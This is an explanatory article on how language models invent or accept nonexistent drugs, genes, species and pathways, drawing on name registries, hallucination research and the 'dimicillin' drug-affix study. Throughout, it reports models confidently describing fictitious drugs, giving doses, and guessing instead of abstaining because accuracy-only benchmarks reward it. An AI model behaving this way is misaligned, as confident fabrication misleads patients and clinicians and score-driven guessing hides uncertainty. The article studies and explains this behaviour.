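# Invented drugs, genes and pathways in language models' answers to biomedical questions

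## What counts as a fabricated drug, gene or pathway?

Language models sometimes answer biomedical questions with drugs, genes, species or pathways that do not exist, or take a nonexistent one from the question and describe it as though it were real. For example, in *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) made up the name of a nonexistent drug, dimicillin, by joining a meaningless opening, "dimi-", to "-cillin", the ending that marks penicillin-type antibiotics. When asked about dimicillin, language models described it as an antibiotic used to treat bacterial infections.

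A fabricated entity is a named drug, gene, species, pathway or similar thing that does not exist but is presented as real in an answer. Errors about real entities do not count. An answer that recommends ampicillin for high blood pressure is wrong, and perhaps more dangerous than one that names an invented drug such as "dimicillin", but it is not a fabrication because ampicillin exists. A pharmacist could catch dimicillin by checking a good list of drug names, whereas catching the ampicillin error takes medical knowledge.

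A language model produces both kinds of answer in the same way. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. Training on a very large body of text sets those probabilities. The procedure itself doesn't include checking a list of existing drugs, and the model can predict the pharmacology that usually follows an ending such as "-cillin" from the ending alone.

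### What researchers mean by hallucination

Such output is usually called "hallucination", but researchers disagree about what the word covers. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, use it for text that is fluent and grammatical but factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. The benchmark *HALoGEN* (2025) has a similarly broad definition, which covers any conflict with established knowledge or with the material in the prompt. It sorts errors by their likely origin, which can be incorrect recall of training data, errors in the training data, or fabrication. Dimicillin looks most like fabrication, though the origin of an error is rarely clear from the answer alone.

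Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, think the wide definition runs separate problems together. They distinguish errors by what one has to compare the answer with:

- An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the input. Their example is a document which states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. A user asks where the games were according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true, and it is still a hallucination, because the question was about the document.
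- An extrinsic hallucination departs from the training data, and the input can neither support nor refute it. A model that places the latest Summer Olympics in Cape Town, which has never hosted them, commits this error. So does one that describes the stock of a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore.
- A failure of factuality is a conflict with the world. A model whose training data end in September 2023 will name Tokyo as the latest host city. That was out of date by late 2024, but Bang and colleagues do not call it a hallucination, since it agrees with what the model had to learn from.

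Under this scheme, the dimicillin answer is both an extrinsic hallucination and a factual error, but an answer about a biomedical name can be one without the other. If a model's training data include a hoax paper about a made-up drug, repeating the drug's name is consistent with the data and so is not a hallucination in the HalluLens sense, but the drug is still fabricated. Conversely, a real drug may be missing from the training data because it was named after the model was trained. An answer that flatly denies the drug exists would be false, so it is safer for the model to abstain by saying that it does not recognise the name.

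Outsiders seldom know exactly what a model's training data contain, so it is hard to establish that an answer departs from those data. Bang and colleagues avoid this problem in one of their tests by using nonexistent names, because no training data should contain facts about a thing that does not exist. Testers need a reason to be sure that the thing does not exist, and this is unusually easy to find in biomedicine, where official bodies and curators keep registries of names.

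### Drug names

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the naming authority for most modern medicines and selects one international nonproprietary name (INN) for each active substance. WHO's *Guidance on the use of international nonproprietary names (INNs) for pharmaceutical substances* (2017) describes the procedure. A manufacturer or inventor applies, a panel of experts agrees on a name, and WHO publishes it as a proposal. People then have four months to object before the name can become a recommended INN.

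Drug names in WHO's system usually have an arbitrary opening and a standard affix, which WHO calls a "stem", that signals the drug's class. Beta blockers end in "-olol", and antibiotics derived from 6-aminopenicillanic acid end in "-cillin". Mo and colleagues constructed "dimicillin" in nearly the same way as WHO's experts construct names, so it looks like a real drug name, but it refers to no substance and isn't on WHO's list.

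That list held some 9,300 names in 2017 and keeps growing. The experts discussed 244 new requests at one recent meeting, according to WHO's *Health products policy and standards* page. The affixes also change, and the latest supplement to them is WHO's *INN Stem Book Addendum 202602-2024* (2026).

Even a complete and current list of international nonproprietary names (INNs) would not contain every real drug. WHO does not select INNs for mixtures, herbal substances or homeopathic products, or for old medicines with settled names, such as morphine and codeine. Experimental compounds are a larger gap, because WHO expects a drug to have reached phase II clinical trials before its maker applies for an INN, and asks companies to use a code until the recommended name is published. A string of letters and digits in a model's answer may therefore be the code for a real compound that is not on any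 INN list. National names add a little more confusion, since the INN paracetamol and the American name acetaminophen refer to the same substance.

A drug can be on the list without being in medical use. The cumulative list marks substances that their makers abandoned or never sold, and WHO's *INN Recommended List 94* (2025) carries a notice that inclusion is not a recommendation for medical use. A drug also keeps its name when regulators withdraw it from sale, so a model that recommends a withdrawn drug has made a bad recommendation but has not invented a drug.

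### Gene symbols

The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC) at the University of Cambridge is the comparable authority for human genes. Under its guidelines, each gene it names gets a unique symbol, a descriptive name and a numbered identifier. The database held 44,476 genes in September 2025, of which 19,294 code for proteins, according to Seal, Braschi and colleagues in *Genenames.org* (2025). By 18 August 2026 the official table had 45,040 approved records, according to *An Endothelial Address for the Sphingosine 1-Phosphate Axis*, a cancer study that used the table to match gene names across datasets.

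Gene symbols change more than those totals suggest. HGNC renamed *BVES*, short for "blood vessel epicardial substance", to *POPDC1* because the gene is not specific to blood vessels. HGNC also declines some symbols that researchers have already published. One group called its gene *DAGAR*, but HGNC approved *DAGARR*, which is easier to find in a literature search. A check against approved symbols alone would wrongly count *DAGAR* as invented. HGNC's checking tool therefore also covers previous, alias and withdrawn symbols, and a gene's numbered identifier stays the same when its symbol changes. Some old symbols still match more than one gene. The cancer study found two, *QARS* and *C18orf21*, and had to use HGNC's annotations to resolve them.

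With genes, though, it can be unclear whether the gene itself exists, even when the name is real. HGNC's definition of a gene includes those with no demonstrated function, which researchers may recognise by their sequence, transcription or similarity to other genes. *C17orf50*, for example, is named only for an open reading frame, a stretch of DNA that could encode a protein. Some predicted genes are less certain still and have only a label made of "LOC" and a number, which the American database NCBI Gene assigns temporarily to genes that lack a true symbol, as *Protein-coding genes in humans and model mammals (mouse, rat and pig)* explains. There are many of these. For *SciHorizon-Gene*, Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) assembled records on more than 190,000 human genes from NCBI Gene and other sources, over four times the number with an HGNC symbol. A real "LOC" label may therefore look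 like gibberish, and readers couldn't tell it from an invented one by its appearance.

A gene's status can also change. HGNC listed *RNU2-2* as a pseudogene, a nonfunctional relative of a working gene, until researchers linked it to a neurodevelopmental disorder.

### Species and pathways

Species have two-part names, a genus followed by a specific epithet, as in *Mus musculus*, the house mouse. No single body maintains a list of them all. The food-safety *Guidance on the characterisation of microorganisms in support of the risk assessment* refers readers to one registry for bacteria, two others for fungi and an international committee for viruses. *TYGS and LPSN in 2025* (Freese, Meier-Kolthoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that LPSN, the bacterial registry and among the best kept, contains more than 59,000 names, of which over 34,000 are validly published under the international code for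 bacteria and archaea. Scientists proposed many of the rest in print without completing the formalities.

A bacterium can have several valid names. A meeting report on bacterial nomenclature, also titled *What's in a name?*, corrects the widespread belief that the newest must replace the others. Different groups of organisms can also share a name. *NCBITaxonomy.jl* gives the example of *Io*, which is both a genus of plants and a genus of molluscs. A checker who finds *Io* in a database still has to work out which genus the answer refers to.

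Pathways are the hardest case. A pathway is a series of molecular reactions or signals that together do some job in the cell, and someone has to decide where it starts and stops. The two databases researchers consult most often, KEGG and Reactome, are curated collections, not naming authorities. KEGG's curators draw its pathway maps by hand from the published literature, and KEGG's *Current Statistics* (2026) lists 586 of them on 2 June. Reactome, which concentrates on human biology, had 2,825 pathways in September 2025, according to *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026* (Ragueneau, Gong and colleagues, 2025). Much of that difference probably comes from how finely each database divides the same processes. KEGG's reference maps also merge pathways from several organisms, so a map may not describe what happens in any one of them (*Enzyme Databases in the Era of Omics and Artificial Intelligence*).

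Ragueneau and colleagues acknowledge that Reactome covers only a fraction of human molecular physiology. They also found 62 retracted papers among its references, and after a review they removed 18 reactions and revised 66. A pathway name's absence from Reactome is therefore weak evidence that a model invented it. The name may be a synonym, describe a known process more narrowly or broadly, or refer to biology that curators have not yet added.

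The same asymmetry holds, less severely, for drugs, genes and species. Finding a name in the right registry comes close to proving that somebody has described the thing, but a missing name is much weaker evidence that nobody has, until one has also searched for aliases, old names and codes, and checked neighbouring registries.

Some researchers check names against a large collection of text instead of a registry. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, generated more than 62,000 names by recombining parts of real ones, about 30,000 of them from medical vocabulary, and kept only those with no exact match in a corpus of 3.4 billion documents. This method can screen far more names than anyone could check by hand, but a name's absence from the corpus does not prove that the thing it describes does not exist. For example, one of their medical terms, "levamisole dermatitis", joins a real drug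 to a real kind of skin inflammation, and a patient may have had the condition even though the phrase did not occur in those documents.

### Invention and acceptance

A fabricated drug, gene or pathway appears in an answer either because the model made up the name (invention) or because the prompt already contained the made-up name and the model answered as if it were real (acceptance). Dimicillin was a case of acceptance, since Mo and colleagues had put the word in the question.

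Either route can also lead to a real but unsupported claim, which names something that exists but is not justified by the evidence in the question. Acceptance then means going along with a false premise about a real thing. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of error, illustrated here with made-up exchanges.

| | Nonexistent | Real but unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Asked to list penicillin-type antibiotics, the model includes "dimicillin". | Asked which pathway a set of genes shares, the model names interleukin-15 signalling, a real pathway to which those genes do not point. |
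| Acceptance | Asked how much dimicillin to give a child, the model replies with a dose. | Asked why oxacillin, a real antibiotic, lowers blood pressure, the model explains a mechanism. |

Tests concentrate on whether models accept nonexistent names. Examples are PhantomBench, the dimicillin experiment and the HalluLens test, which includes fictitious medicines, animals and plants. This approach is practical because the tester knows in advance that the name refers to nothing, so any information about it counts as an error. However, results depend on how the question is worded. Jung and Gonen separate questions that ask whether a thing exists from questions that presume it does, such as when it was first introduced. Even frontier models were more likely to answer instead of abstaining when the question presumed existence.

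Measuring invention takes more work, because someone has to let the model write freely, pick out every name and look each one up. *HALoGEN* automates this kind of check. It splits about 150,000 model outputs into single facts and compares each with a knowledge source, but it covers fields such as programming and scientific attribution, not drug or gene names.

Huang and colleagues test for unsupported statements about real genes. When the databases record no value for a gene's property, the test counts any response as a hallucination unless it says that there is no right answer. This rule is strict, because a gap in a database may only mean that nobody has done the experiment, but it is right for a model, which has no more evidence than the curators had. False premises about real drugs and genes are closest to general research on questions with false presuppositions, which Mo and colleagues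 cite as related to their own work.

A result for one type of fabrication does not carry over to another. A model that declines every question about the fake drug dimicillin may still invent an antibiotic when asked for a list.

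## Why do models answer about things that do not exist?

A model can learn to make things up even from text that contains no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace this to two stages of development. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text that includes facts too rare to learn reliably. Developers then refine the model and compare versions of it, mostly with tests that reward guessing.

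### Facts that follow no pattern

Pretraining works well where text follows rules. A model learns the rules of spelling from millions of sentences and can apply them to a sentence it has never seen. Birthdays follow no rule, so if the training data leave out somebody's birthday, the model can't work it out from the rest of the data. But it has still learned that a date comes after "was born on". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the paper, adds that spelling errors disappear as models grow, whereas errors about rare, arbitrary facts do not.

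Biomedicine has many facts that cannot be worked out from a rule, such as the digits in an experimental compound's company code or the number in a predicted gene's temporary "LOC" label.

Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors by comparing writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, which someone has to tell apart. Any language model can do this job if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Writing only valid statements is at least as hard, since the writer implicitly makes the same judgment about everything it could write. The theorem is:

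error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. Their ratio is tiny for birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, here the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often they occur in the text it imitates. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its training score just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

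For facts with no pattern, the bound reduces to the rule of thumb that the error rate should be at least the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts seen once matter because they can be used to estimate how common unseen facts are, with a method that Alan Turing devised. If a fifth of the items in a large sample appear only once, roughly a fifth of further draws will be items not in the sample. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier version of this bound, without prompts or the option of answering "I don't know".

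Fabrication isn't inevitable. The bound applies to calibrated, pretrained models, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Repetition in the training data may not prevent fabrication, though. Most publications are mentioned several times online, yet models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles, and this is probably also true for the names of drugs and genes.

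A fictitious name is a more extreme case than a rare birthday, since no description of dimicillin's effects could be right. A pretrained model is still likely to produce one, because text that names a drug nearly always goes on to describe it, and people rarely write that a drug does not exist.

### Tests that reward guessing

Training after pretraining reduces errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it will not eliminate them as long as the most influential tests score answers only as right or wrong.

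Suppose a model is 40% sure of an answer. If a right answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a guess scores 0.4 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, a guess averages 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points, and the model should abstain. In general, with a penalty of L points, guessing scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L).

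| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess at 40% confidence | Confidence above which guessing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.2 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.4 | 75% |
| 9 | −5.0 | 90% |

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use the scoring in the first row. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit for admitting uncertainty, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains errors. Few developers admit to training directly on these benchmarks, but the scores influence which data, methods and models they choose.

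*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and got over three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank it below o4-mini.

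They also tried a simple remedy on four frontier models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). The model answered each question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Their scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. That looks like a good trade for anyone who has to rely on the answers, but the model does worse if it is judged on accuracy alone.

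When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in each question, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. With the rule stated but without the remedy, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time.

### How often leading models guess

The company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that does penalise wrong answers. The net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 point. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", defined as

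incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

It is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, though readers could easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong.

The rate varies widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026). Its October 2026 article "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The effort setting also matters, since Carbon at medium effort had a rate of only 4% in early December.

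A model can have a high rate even when it answers most questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 led the early December table with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67, so about 12% of its answers must have been wrong. That is over half of the 21% it did not get right. Conversely, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis.

The hallucination rate can mislead. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, one model gets 80 right and 12 wrong and declines 8, so its hallucination rate is 60% (12 of the 20 it did not get right). A second model gets 10 right and 9 wrong and declines 81, so its rate is 10% (9 of 90). But when they do answer, the first model is wrong 13% of the time and the second 47%.

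These figures also have little direct bearing on dimicillin. The original benchmark had 6,000 questions in six fields, including health, which Artificial Analysis drew from academic and industry sources. The questions have real answers, so the rate measures how often a model guesses when it lacks a fact, not how often it accepts an invented name. When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) came out, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Comparisons with later results need care, because in October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores.

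### Signals for known and unknown names

A model's internal activity often carries information about whether it can recall facts about a named thing. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for this information in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many components, only a few of them active at once. The paper tested names of basketball players, films, songs and cities. It counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong.

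Some components were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the components for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" and to an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". The most general components were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of name.

Ferrando and colleagues then altered this activity to see whether the model's answers changed. Boosting the "unknown" component made the smaller Gemma model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. The unaltered model declined to answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it made up an answer when the "known" component was boosted. On average, boosting that component reduced refusals only slightly, and the effects were weaker in the larger models.

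Anthropic's March 2025 circuit study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but recognising a name switches that default off. This misfires when the name is familiar but the model lacks the fact in question, and the model then produces something plausible instead of declining.

A made-up name with familiar parts, such as a standard drug affix, could cause the same misfire, but neither study tested drugs or genes. Even a perfect signal of this kind would not distinguish an invented gene from an obscure real one, because "unknown" in Ferrando's experiment means that the model cannot recall facts about the name.

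Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, asked why models answer even when they have signs that they shouldn't. In ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, they compared the scores of the most likely token to start an answer and the most likely token to start an abstention, measured just before the first word of the reply. The difference between the scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions much better than chance, but the answer token still scored higher on 27% of the unanswerable ones. This figure ranged from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

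Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of its components. Components in earlier layers favour answering, while later ones favour abstaining, often too weakly to prevent an answer. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which declining comes first, though the models were different and the questions had no definite answer or came with passages that lacked the necessary information, rather than containing invented names. A small classifier using the activity of these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did, so the models evidently contained some useful information that did not affect their replies.

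### Going along with the question

The question "How much dimicillin should a child take?" assumes that dimicillin, an invented drug, exists. The natural reply is a dose, and any better reply has to reject that assumption. People make the same kind of mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, borrow the term "semantic illusion" from psychology. They use it for any confident error that a model corrects under a different wording, instruction or sampling setting that adds no information. If nothing they try produces the right answer, and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. Existing remedies worked far better on illusions than on confabulations, which suggests that a model often has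 the relevant knowledge but fails to apply it.

The dimicillin answer is hard to classify because a model may describe what the drug treats and still answer "no" when asked whether it exists. These are different questions, since only the second raises the possibility that there is no such drug. Asking about existence first is sensible but not a reliable check. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

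If a reply starts by treating something invented as real, the rest tends to build on that, because the model predicts each new token from the text so far. For example, after a first sentence that calls dimicillin an antibiotic, the model is more likely to give a dose and list side effects.

Training probably also encourages models to answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers use such ratings to build reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, so the reward models favor confident, fluent answers too. Helmholtz HZI's *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy* attributes confident fabrications about microbes to the same kind of training. That is plausible, but neither source measures how much this training contributes to the acceptance of invented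 names. A lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because models also comply with illogical requests about real drugs even when they have good knowledge of those drugs.

Ordinary tests do little to counteract models' tendency to answer about things that do not exist. Nearly every test question is about something real, so a model that answers as if every drug in a question exists loses almost no points.

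### Guesses, confabulations or hallucinations?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks "hallucination" is the wrong word. According to a summary in *Worth Reading* (2026), a post on the ipSpace blog, he argues that models make "shameless guesses" because training rewards right answers and does not penalise wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues' exam analogy is similar.

In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, some readers disputed the claim about training. One pointed out that pretraining does penalise errors, since a model's loss is higher the less probability it gave to the actual next token. It is unclear what a further penalty for guessing would mean at that stage. The objection seems right, but it doesn't refute the incentive argument, which Kalai and colleagues make about later training. A zoology lecturer replied that some exams do penalise guesses and described taking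 off 0.3 points for a wrong answer. By the formula above, guessing then raises the expected score only when confidence is above about 23%.

Others preferred "confabulation", the clinical term for false accounts that patients give to fill gaps in memory, without meaning to deceive. One reader added that brain activity can differ between true and false memories even when people report both with equal conviction, and compared this to the internal signals in language models. Alexander answered that an earlier draft had included an explanation based on a memory disorder, but that this now seemed misleading because it was unclear how training would encourage that kind of error.

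The argument over the word "hallucination" is partly about blame. One commenter defended it because a new name could help the technology shed a bad reputation. *Worth Reading* suggests the opposite, that "hallucination" was itself a marketing masterstroke, since people are not usually responsible for their hallucinations but are responsible for "bullshit". In *Just noise in the neurons*, von Csefalvay objects to the word because hallucinating means perceiving something that isn't there, and a language model doesn't perceive anything.

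Researchers have not settled on what "hallucination" or "confabulation" means. Kim and colleagues found that only 35% of the papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses "confabulation" for unsupported answers that are arbitrary or change from one attempt to the next. If a model gave dimicillin the same false use every time, regardless of how the question was worded, its answer would fit Kim's definition of hallucination but not this definition of confabulation.

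The word "guess" fits when a right answer exists and the model is unsure of it, and it usefully draws attention to how tests are scored. It fits invented drugs less well. Dimicillin treats nothing, so there is no right answer to guess, and the mistake is to assume that there is one. "Confabulation" fits that case better, but it also suggests sincere belief, which is hard to attribute to a model whose internal activity may mark the name as unknown.

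## How does a drug's name lead a model to invent its effects?

Dimicillin does not exist, so a model that describes its effects most likely infers them from the affix "-cillin", which the name shares with real penicillins. A doctor who came across an unfamiliar "-cillin" would also guess that it was a penicillin, and then presumably look it up.

Mo and colleagues measured how much models depend on this clue, first with made-up names and then with real drugs. They call it a "morphological shortcut", after morphology, the study of how words are built from parts.

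### Three names for every affix

The American Medical Association publishes a list of 655 drug-name affixes, each with a definition of the class and an example drug. Mo and colleagues made two new names from each example drug. For instance, they turned ampicillin into dimicillin, which keeps the affix "-cillin", and dimiglimto, which starts like dimicillin but has a meaningless ending. They call the first kind of name "fake" and the second "nonce", the linguists' term for a word coined for a single occasion.

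Nonce names such as dimiglimto serve as the control. If a model describes dimiglimto as readily as dimicillin, it will describe almost any name that a question presents as a drug. If it describes only dimicillin, the affix must be the cause, because the two names are otherwise identical.

The made-up openings are pronounceable, about as long as the ones they replace, and absent from Wikipedia and the Merriam-Webster dictionary. Mo and colleagues also searched Google for every fake name and read the first ten results to check that no medication had that exact spelling. A search of drug registries and company codes would have been more thorough, but a random opening is unlikely to produce a real drug's name.

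They then gave the models two tasks:

- In the multiple-choice task, the question is "What is dimicillin?" and the options are the definition that fits the affix, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug".
- In the open-ended task, the question is whether dimicillin is effective and appropriate for treating a condition, which is one that the real drug treats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the answer treated the name as a real medication.

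Two people labelled 300 of the open-ended answers to check the judge, whose labels matched theirs on 92%. The judge detected only about 84% of the answers that treated a name as real, so the acceptance rates are probably a little too low. But its instructions counted any discussion of the name in a biological or medical context as acceptance, so a guess that the drug was a penicillin could count even if the answer labelled it as a guess.

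### What ten models answered

Mo and colleagues tested four general models (Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.1 70B), three smaller open ones (Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Olmo 3 7B) and three that their developers had tuned for medicine (MedGemma 4B, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B and Meditron3-7B). None of them is among today's strongest models.

Models gave more definitions that fitted the affix, or more answers that treated the drug as real, for fake names than for nonce names. In the multiple-choice task, the effect was stronger in larger models. Llama 3.1 70B and the Gemini models inferred the drug's class from the affix more often than the 7B models did, as one would expect if larger models know the affixes better.

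The medically tuned models did worst on the open-ended task. Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT often treated fake and nonce names as valid medications, just as they did real ones. Mo and colleagues give detailed figures for three models. The overall rates below are averages of those figures, weighted by the number of drugs in each group.

| Model | Chose the definition that fits the affix: real names | Fake names | Treated the drug as real in an open answer: real names | Fake names |
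|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 43% | 23% | 55% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 54% | 25% | 74% | 36% |
| Meditron3-7B | 63% | 33% | 86% | 71% |

Meditron3 is a medically tuned version of the Qwen model in the row above it, so comparing the two gives some idea of what the tuning did. Acceptance of real drugs rose by 12 percentage points and acceptance of fake ones by 35. The first column suggests that the tuned model contains more pharmacological knowledge, but it is much worse at telling real drugs from fake ones. A likely reason is that medical training text, like ordinary test questions, hardly ever mentions drugs that do not exist.

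On the multiple-choice questions, models chose the same definitions more often for fake names than for nonce names. This comparison matters more than the fake-name rates, which look low given that random guessing would reach 25%.

Choosing the antibiotic definition for dimicillin may also not be a mistake, because the affix "-cillin" does indicate a penicillin. If dimicillin were a new drug, "penicillin-type antibiotic" would be the right answer and "non-existent drug" would be wrong. The best answer is that the name looks like a penicillin but the model does not recognise it, and the multiple-choice task does not offer that option. The model can give that answer in the open-ended task, so that task provides better evidence of a problem.

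When the models accepted a fake drug, they usually expressed no uncertainty. Only 1.8% of such answers from Gemini 3 Flash did, against 27% from Olmo 3 and 34% from Meditron3. A confident tone was also not a reliable sign of knowledge, because Olmo 3 hedged about equally often on fake and real drugs, while Gemini 3 Flash and Meditron3 hedged more often on the real ones.

Two variations make the wording of the tasks a less likely explanation. In one, Mo and colleagues asked only "What is dimicillin?", with no options and no mention of a disease. In the other, they attached affixes to everyday words, as in "tablecillin". Models still tended to treat the names as medications and make up properties for them, even when a name contained a familiar word like "table". Meditron3 overgeneralised most in both variations, and the reasoning version of Olmo 3 overgeneralised least.

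Asking models to reason before they answered also made them more cautious about fake names, but slightly more likely to reject real drugs.

The strength of the effect depended on the affix. When Mo and colleagues tried each affix with ten different openings on two models, some affixes produced the effect every time and others only with certain openings. Many of the most reliable ones belong to cancer drugs that inhibit a particular protein, such as PARP or EGFR. An affix that signals such a narrow class gives the model a lot to write about.

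### Separating the affix from the rest of the name

The affix is the model's only clue to what a fictitious drug does. A correct answer about a real drug, however, might come from the affix or from knowledge of that drug. To tell which, Mo and colleagues replaced parts of real drug names and measured how the model's probabilities changed.

Mo and colleagues use "stem" for the part of the name that is particular to one drug, such as "ampi-", whereas WHO uses it for the affix. The scores below use Mo and colleagues' definition.

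Each real drug name has four versions. Let *p* be the probability the model assigns to the definition that fits the affix or, in the open-ended task, to "Yes" rather than "No". The two letters in each subscript show whether the stem and the affix, in that order, are real (R) or nonce (N). The probabilities in this table are made up for illustration.

| Version | Example | Symbol | Illustrative probability |
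|---|---|---|---|
| Real stem, real affix | ampicillin | p_RR | 0.9 |
| Nonce stem, real affix | dimicillin | p_NR | 0.7 |
| Real stem, nonce affix | ampiglimto | p_RN | 0.2 |
| Nonce stem, nonce affix | dimiglimto | p_NN | 0.1 |

The total signal is p_RR − p_NN, the difference that the real name makes compared with a meaningless one. In the example it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Three scores divide it up:

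affix score = (p_NR − p_NN) / (p_RR − p_NN) = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75

stem score = (p_RN − p_NN) / (p_RR − p_NN) = 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125

holistic score = (p_RR − p_NR − p_RN + p_NN) / (p_RR − p_NN) = 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125

The affix score is the share of the signal that comes back when only the affix is real, and the stem score is the share that comes back when only the stem is. The holistic score is the remaining share, which appears only when the right stem and affix occur together. A high holistic score suggests that the model knows the drug as a whole word. The numerators add up to the total signal, so the three scores add up to 1. In this example, three-quarters of the model's apparent knowledge of ampicillin would be knowledge of the affix "-cillin".

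Mo and colleagues compute each score for ten sets of nonce parts and average the results. A score can exceed 1 or fall below 0, so the scores are not true percentages. An affix score above 1 means fictitious names with the drug's affix tend to increase the model's confidence more than the drug's own name does.

### How 653 real drugs divide

Mo and colleagues applied the scores to 653 real drugs, after leaving out two with irregular names. They put a drug in the "no signal" category if its average total signal minus one standard deviation was 0.1 or less. Otherwise, the highest score decided the category if it led the next highest by at least 0.1. If it did not, they called the drug mixed. The ampicillin example would count as affix-dependent if its total signal varied little between the ten sets.

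| Category | Olmo 3, multiple-choice | Olmo 3, open-ended | Qwen2.5, multiple-choice | Qwen2.5, open-ended | Meditron3, multiple-choice | Meditron3, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 115 | 172 | 157 | 187 | 152 | 97 |
| Affix | 120 | 80 | 206 | 110 | 204 | 39 |
| Stem | 11 | 34 | 9 | 60 | 9 | 23 |
| Mixed | 23 | 33 | 31 | 38 | 46 | 20 |
| No signal | 384 | 334 | 250 | 258 | 242 | 474 |

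All three models depended on the affix for more drugs in the multiple-choice task than in the open-ended one. That makes sense because the affix directly indicates a drug's class but is a weaker clue to whether the drug suits a particular condition.

In most columns, the drugs with no signal are the largest group. Ai2, the non-profit institute that develops Olmo, emphasises this result in *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026). It reports that 51–59% of the drugs showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge in Olmo 3, and that another 12–18% appeared to depend on the affix. Ai2 adds that relying on affixes is not necessarily a problem, since they carry real information about a drug's class, but it is concerned that the model may rely on the class instead of knowledge of the particular drug.

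A model can show "no signal" for opposite reasons. For most of these drugs, Olmo 3 in the open-ended task leans towards "No" for both the real name and nonsense names, while Meditron3 leans towards "Yes" for both. The yes-or-no probability also only roughly predicts what a model will write. Olmo 3 favoured "Yes" for 23% of its 334 no-signal drugs but treated 48% of them as real when it wrote a full answer.

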